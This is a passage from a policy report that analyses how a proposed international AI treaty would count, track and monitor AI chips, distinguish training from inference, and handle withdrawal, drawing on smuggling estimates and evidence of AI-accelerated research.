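| Satellite and aerial images | 10,000 and up | 10,000 and up |
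| Monitoring of electricity use | None (some help from 10,000 up) | 10,000 and up |
| Sales and supply records | 1,000 and up | All covered sizes |
| Inspections | 100 and up | 100 and up |
| Interviews with technicians and others | 100 and up | None (some help at all sizes) |
| Payment or storage for owners | 16 to 100 | None (some help at all sizes) |
| Sting operations | 16 to 100 | Not used |
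| Monitoring of the black market | 16 to 100 | 16 to 10,000 |
| Whistleblowers | None (some help at all sizes) | All covered sizes |

A government can search for chips within its borders by making reporting compulsory, demanding complete sales records, questioning the people who build and cool data centres, and sending police to suspicious sites. Its agents can also pose as buyers or sellers of illegal chips, which foreign inspectors could hardly do without offending the host state. These methods should find most clusters of a few hundred chips, because someone had to sell, install and maintain them. Clusters of 20 or 30 chips in start-ups and university departments would take longer to find, though universities usually keep good records of what they buy.

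### Proving to a rival that nothing is hidden

Foreign verification has to work even if the host government is hiding chips. Other countries could then place little trust in its searches and reports, and inspectors who see only samples of the sales records may miss a gap. Scher and colleagues call this a significant challenge. They think intelligence services can probably locate sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and are unsure about 1,000. Yet 1,000 chips could complete a banned run in 12 days. To find sites between those sizes, a rival would depend heavily on whistleblowers, spies and records.

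Smuggling has left records of AI chips in China incomplete. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to the country since October 2022, and Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have been smuggled in. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million), roughly a third of China's computing power.

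Epoch AI reached its estimate in two ways. First, it added up the known allegations, which come to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted the total for false reports and undetected smuggling. In the largest case, prosecutors accuse employees of the American server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that sent them on to China. For the second estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers on China's grey market by the volumes they seem to handle. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000. These agree fairly well, but the first depends on a guess that journalists and investigators detect about a quarter of the trade, and Epoch AI thinks the share could be anywhere from 10% to 80%.

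Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

If China submitted a register now, American analysts would have to compare it with an estimate of smuggled chips whose upper end is more than five times its lower end. If the register left out 100,000 H100s, the total would still look plausible, and those chips, working together, could reach the cap in under three hours. Counts of China's other computers are also uncertain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese AI computing as lower bounds because so little information is public. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls for rules requiring sellers to identify their customers, and expresses the hope that Washington secretly keeps a credible estimate of its own.

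China would have an even larger stock to check in the United States. Epoch AI estimates that about 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. That implies about 14 million H100-equivalents in the United States at the end of 2025, so a 1% error in the US register would amount to about 140,000 H100-equivalents.

The smuggling figures probably overstate how many chips private owners could hide under an agreement. Selling the banned chips is legal inside China, so the Chinese police have had no reason to look for them. Once Beijing had signed, they would, and dealers who now advertise for customers would be easy to find. The figures are better evidence of how poorly an outsider can count chips in a country that does not cooperate.

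A government that hid chips would still need engineers, electricians and guards, any of whom might talk. MIRI expects whistleblowers, since states would sign such an agreement only if fear of AI were already widespread. Whistleblowing seems more likely in a project with thousands of staff than among a few carefully chosen people running 1,000 chips, and in a country where people can report a secret programme without risking prison.

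Scher and colleagues therefore want states to start counting each other's chips before any agreement takes effect, by gathering intelligence and voluntarily exchanging lists of their large data centres. Inspectors would then have an independent figure to compare with the first register. Counting would also be easier now than later, because the number of chips is growing so quickly.

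## How would the making, sale and use of chips be controlled?

Under Article VI, monitors coordinated by the Coalition Technical Body would track every new AI chip until it reached a declared facility. Without this tracking, any register of existing chips would soon be out of date, because manufacturers keep making more.

### From the factory to the data centre

One factory makes the logic chip, which does an AI chip's arithmetic. Another makes the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the logic chip and supply it with data. A packaging plant joins the two, and other companies test the result and build it into servers, which a data centre operator buys and installs. Scher and colleagues want monitoring at every stage, though they leave the methods to a future annex. If monitors could not track a plant's output, the plant would have to stop making AI chips until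 they could. A plant that closed or switched to other products would stay under oversight until the technical body was satisfied.

If monitoring starts at fabrication, monitors can check the count from one stage of production against the next. A packaging plant that takes in 10,000 processors should send out 10,000 finished chips, minus any rejects it can show inspectors. Small gaps matter because 1% of the 2 million H100-equivalents that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 could complete a banned training run within a day. Monitors would also have to track chips after they are sold, because the largest alleged smuggling case involves finished servers.

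The closest precedent is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. For thirteen years, inspectors could watch the gates of former missile factories, and weigh or sometimes x-ray any vehicle big enough to carry a missile. Chips are much smaller, and it is hard to tell from the outside what they can do. But Scher and colleagues think inspectors could recognise today's AI chips by their large HBM capacity and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. Phone chips from the same factories could then be sold much as before.

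### Who may buy chips, and the machines that make them

| Goods | Within or between member states | To anyone else |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumed approved, but tracked | Presumed denied |
| Equipment for making AI chips | Only if the Executive Council agrees by consensus | Presumed denied |
| Other advanced chips and their equipment | Unrestricted | Only with authorisation and tracking |

The rules are stricter for chipmaking equipment than for chips because the equipment's effects last longer. An AI chip is typically useful for only a few years, but a factory can make new ones for many years. Scher and colleagues worry that a country might join the treaty, build up a chip industry with imported machines, and then leave.

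*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* already required approval for equipment sales, based on the risk that the buyer would divert the machines or withdraw from the treaty. The November 2025 version also requires consensus, which gives the United States and China each a veto. Since the rule covers domestic sales, a Chinese toolmaker would need American consent to supply a Chinese AI chip plant, and vice versa. China has been pushing for self-reliance in semiconductors, so it might find this rule harder to accept than foreign inspectors.

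The later version also lets the council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. Without a limit, states could comply with every other rule while building up enough chips to reach ASI soon after leaving the treaty. The limit is supposed to allow for replacing old chips and modest growth. If chips last five years, replacing the 20 million H100-equivalents that companies had sold by the end of 2025 would take 4 million a year. Broadcom shipped half that many in a single quarter, so such a limit would cut production steeply. Setting one would require consensus, so production would stay unlimited if either power objected.

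States outside the agreement could still rent chips in member states over the internet, because monitors would watch those chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that members could ban such rentals too if necessary.

### Is the supply chain still narrow?

MIRI thinks states can monitor chip production because so few companies are involved. NVIDIA designs most AI chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and probably only two or three of its plants run the process used to make most AI chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Two or three companies dominate the production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Scher and colleagues conclude that this supply chain would be relatively easy to monitor and hard to copy in secret. In the later version, they add that China has an emerging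 supply chain of its own.

That caveat has become more important. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the two companies were set to dominate China's market for AI server chips. Analysts cited in *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (Tom's Hardware) expect the shift away from NVIDIA to go much further. *Глава Huawei* (ServerNews, 2026) quotes Huawei's Eric Xu as saying that its Ascend chips already outsell NVIDIA's in China, though the company concedes that figures for NVIDIA's share are hard to collect. Huawei expects its next Ascend chip in early 2027, nine months ahead of schedule, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026) in the state-run *Global Times*.

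Huawei's share of the Chinese market could grow without Huawei making more chips, because NVIDIA's retreat would raise it. Memory also still limits Chinese producers. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year*, found that no Chinese company yet makes high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume. The Chinese memory maker CXMT began mass production on a new platform in September, but the chips it announced were low-power memory, not HBM. Chinese companies raised the prices of new AI chips by up to 50% in two months as memory from global suppliers became more expensive, according to CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026).

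HBM therefore still looks like a bottleneck. But Downing also notes that Huawei ships its own HBM without naming a source, and Article VI could not work if monitors could not trace such a supply. Estimates of Huawei's total output are also poor. SemiAnalysis and Bloomberg published figures for 2025 that differ by 50%.

If China joined, it would have to let monitors into these plants, and whether Beijing declared all its plants would matter more than the number of companies. China could equip a secret plant more easily than almost any other country. The bottleneck argument remains much stronger for countries outside the agreement, which would have to get advanced machines and memory from suppliers inside it.

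Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China would be unlikely to accept it as a separate signatory. Scher and colleagues suggest handling chips much as Taiwan's nuclear activities are handled now. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it declares itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A similar arrangement for chips would solve the problem of inspection but not of trade. If the agreement treated Taiwan as an outsider, the transfer rules would presume against sending it any chip-making equipment. If it treated Taiwan as a member, China could veto each new machine for TSMC's AI chip production.

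### Telling training from inference

Under Article VII, states accept continuous on-site verification of what the chips in declared facilities are doing. The technical body chooses the mix of methods. Inspectors and tamper-proof cameras can check that nobody moves or rewires the chips. Instruments outside the chips can measure power, heat and network traffic. The operator also declares what the chips have run, and the technical body can have some of that work rerun to see whether the results match.

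Inspectors would need to rerun only a sample of the logged jobs. If an operator logged 10,000 jobs and falsified 100 of them, rerunning 300 chosen at random would give inspectors about a 95% chance of picking at least one of the false ones. This works only if a rerun reliably exposes a false entry. It also can't catch work that the operator leaves out of the log, though power readings might reveal it.

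The technical body could also restrict the hardware to make it poorly suited to training. Scher and colleagues' main example is limiting the speed of the connections between chips. When many chips train a model together, each typically works on a different portion of the data and calculates how the parameters should change. The chips then combine their results before the next step. For a model with 100 billion parameters stored as 16-bit numbers, each round of changes comes to 200 gigabytes. Sending that over a connection of one gigabit a second takes 27 minutes, so a run of 100,000 steps would take about five years. In inference, separate copies of the model can answer different users without exchanging anything, and a long answer is only a few kilobytes of text. A large model may need several chips to run, but those can sit in one server and keep their fast connections.

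Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this distinction depends on the training algorithms of 2025. Developers may find methods that need less communication, which is one reason the draft restricts research on distributed training. Reinforcement learning also makes the distinction less clear, because much of the training time goes to generating attempts at tasks, which is inference.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* offers the guess that developers would need at least a year to work around such restrictions, if they could do so at all, and that governments could use the time to build better verification. The guess assumes that AI is not rapidly speeding up research, so it would not apply if an agreement began during an intelligence explosion.

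AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more confident, arguing that inspectors who work alongside staff, question them and examine the equipment could make it extremely difficult to hide unapproved training. MIRI warned in March 2026 that indirect verification is hard to make robust against a determined cheat. Both could be right, since inspectors can question engineers more freely in a commercial data centre than in a military one. Article VII allows less physical access and more automated checks at sensitive sites. This protects legitimate secrets, but it also gives a government good reason to put a forbidden project at such a site.

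Permanent on-site monitoring has some precedent. The IAEA uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals, and American regulators keep two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. Under the draft, if the technical body cannot verify what chips are doing, the operator must switch them off, and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off.

### Security built into the chips

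Better chips could make much of this inspection unnecessary. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* describes chips that could prove their location, stop working without a current licence, or block their own connection to a large cluster. More sophisticated mechanisms might verify what a chip was computing. The later version of MIRI's draft adds a way for the council to remotely disable chips whose use it could not verify.

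In 2024, Aarne, Fist and Withers estimated that ideal mechanisms of this kind would take two to five years to develop. The estimate was for mechanisms that could protect against a capable state that might cheat in secret but would suffer badly if caught. Less secure versions might be ready in months. In 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress, so they counted the two to five years from then. Producing new chips with the mechanisms might take another four years, although they hoped that retrofitting chips that states were already tracking would take only one or two.

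By late 2026, American legislators were focusing on verifying where chips are. The usual proposal is for a computer at a known site to send the chip a signal and time the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of that site. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require some way to verify the location of exported AI chips. In March 2026, an industry group that includes NVIDIA called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But NVIDIA had privately told Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, that it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

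The bill had not become law by mid-November, when Congress was negotiating whether to include it in the annual defence bill. The version that a House committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that this version also lets the department choose periodic audits instead of signals from the chip. Audits on a predictable schedule would give smugglers time to bring chips back before the auditors arrived.

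Even a strong version of the law would do little for an agreement with China. It would cover chips sent abroad but not the majority that stay in the United States, and it would not apply to Huawei's chips. Knowing where a chip is also doesn't show whether it is training a model. The law would help with tracking under Articles V and VI, but carrying out Article VII would still require people on site. MIRI's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that physical inspections could begin immediately if states grant access to their data centres.

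### When inference speeds up research

These methods work better for detecting training than for determining what a finished model is being used for. Scher and colleagues accepted this weakness in 2025, when models did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research much, but wrote that governments would also have to control inference once AI could substantially automate AI development.

There is now good evidence that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, a leading AI company. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident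 that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

The size of the effect is uncertain. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4-fold when it includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. But METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

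*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts AI's share of that acceleration below 50%. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments, and those chips account for part of the gain. The paper models progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45, where labour includes work done by AI. In this model, cutting research compute to a tenth would slow progress to about 35% of its former rate, and making up the difference would take 6.6 times as much labour.

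Tadepalli concludes that regulators should restrict research compute. MIRI's training cap does this only in part, because it limits the size of each run but not the number of runs. A laboratory could run thousands of experiments below 10^22 FLOP without approval, using AI models to design them and analyse the results. Article VIII would forbid much of that research, but MIRI expected to enforce the ban partly by tracking the relatively few people with the right skills. If models can do more of the work, a secret project needs fewer of those people and so has fewer potential whistleblowers.

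Monitors would then have to find out what users are asking models to do. AI companies already screen requests for signs of biological weapons work, but Scher and colleagues are unsure how comprehensive that screening is. Screening for AI research would be harder, since much of it looks like ordinary programming. MIRI's summary says facilities must be able to confirm that chips are not doing prohibited research. On a strict reading, the shutdown rule would therefore apply to any data centre running a model capable of such research, unless someone could reliably monitor its use. States could avoid this by allowing only weaker models, but they would lose some of the benefits that MIRI promises to preserve.

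### Why not destroy the chips?

States could avoid much of this monitoring by destroying AI chips and closing the factories. The main advantage would be a longer breakout time, which is the time a country would need to build ASI after deciding to break the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country starting without chips or a supply chain might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure, and others would probably notice. A country that already had chips could move much faster. China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If all of them could work together at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, they could repeat Grok 4's training in about a week.

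A milder option is to end production and leave existing chips in use. The stock would shrink as chips wore out, but inspectors would still have to check that the factories had closed or were making something else. Scher and colleagues would consider this if tracking new chips proved infeasible.

They decline both options because chips are useful for running existing models, and because they think states can track chips and verify their use. The right to keep using chips under supervision also gives countries a reason to join. They are not certain, and say only that a longer breakout time does not clearly justify shutting off every chip. They made that judgement when inference seemed fairly safe. METR's findings strengthen the case for destroying chips, or at least for switching off more of them until monitors can verify inference.

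If chips stay in use, a state could leave the agreement and take its chips with it. During the twelve-month notice period, a departing state must therefore place all its covered clusters and advanced chip-making equipment under control approved by the Executive Council, or make them permanently unusable. After leaving, it could still face military action if it tried to develop ASI.

A small country might comply under pressure, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China dismantling its AI industry to leave the treaty. Either could also use its seat on the council to block the handover arrangements. Scher and colleagues cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear programme despite sanctions. They suggest stronger barriers to withdrawal for states that want them. The two powers could keep important data centres in third countries, which could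 seize them if either power withdrew. They could also install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's clusters, or build new chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. The licensing scheme would depend on secure chips that, by the draft's estimate, were still years away.
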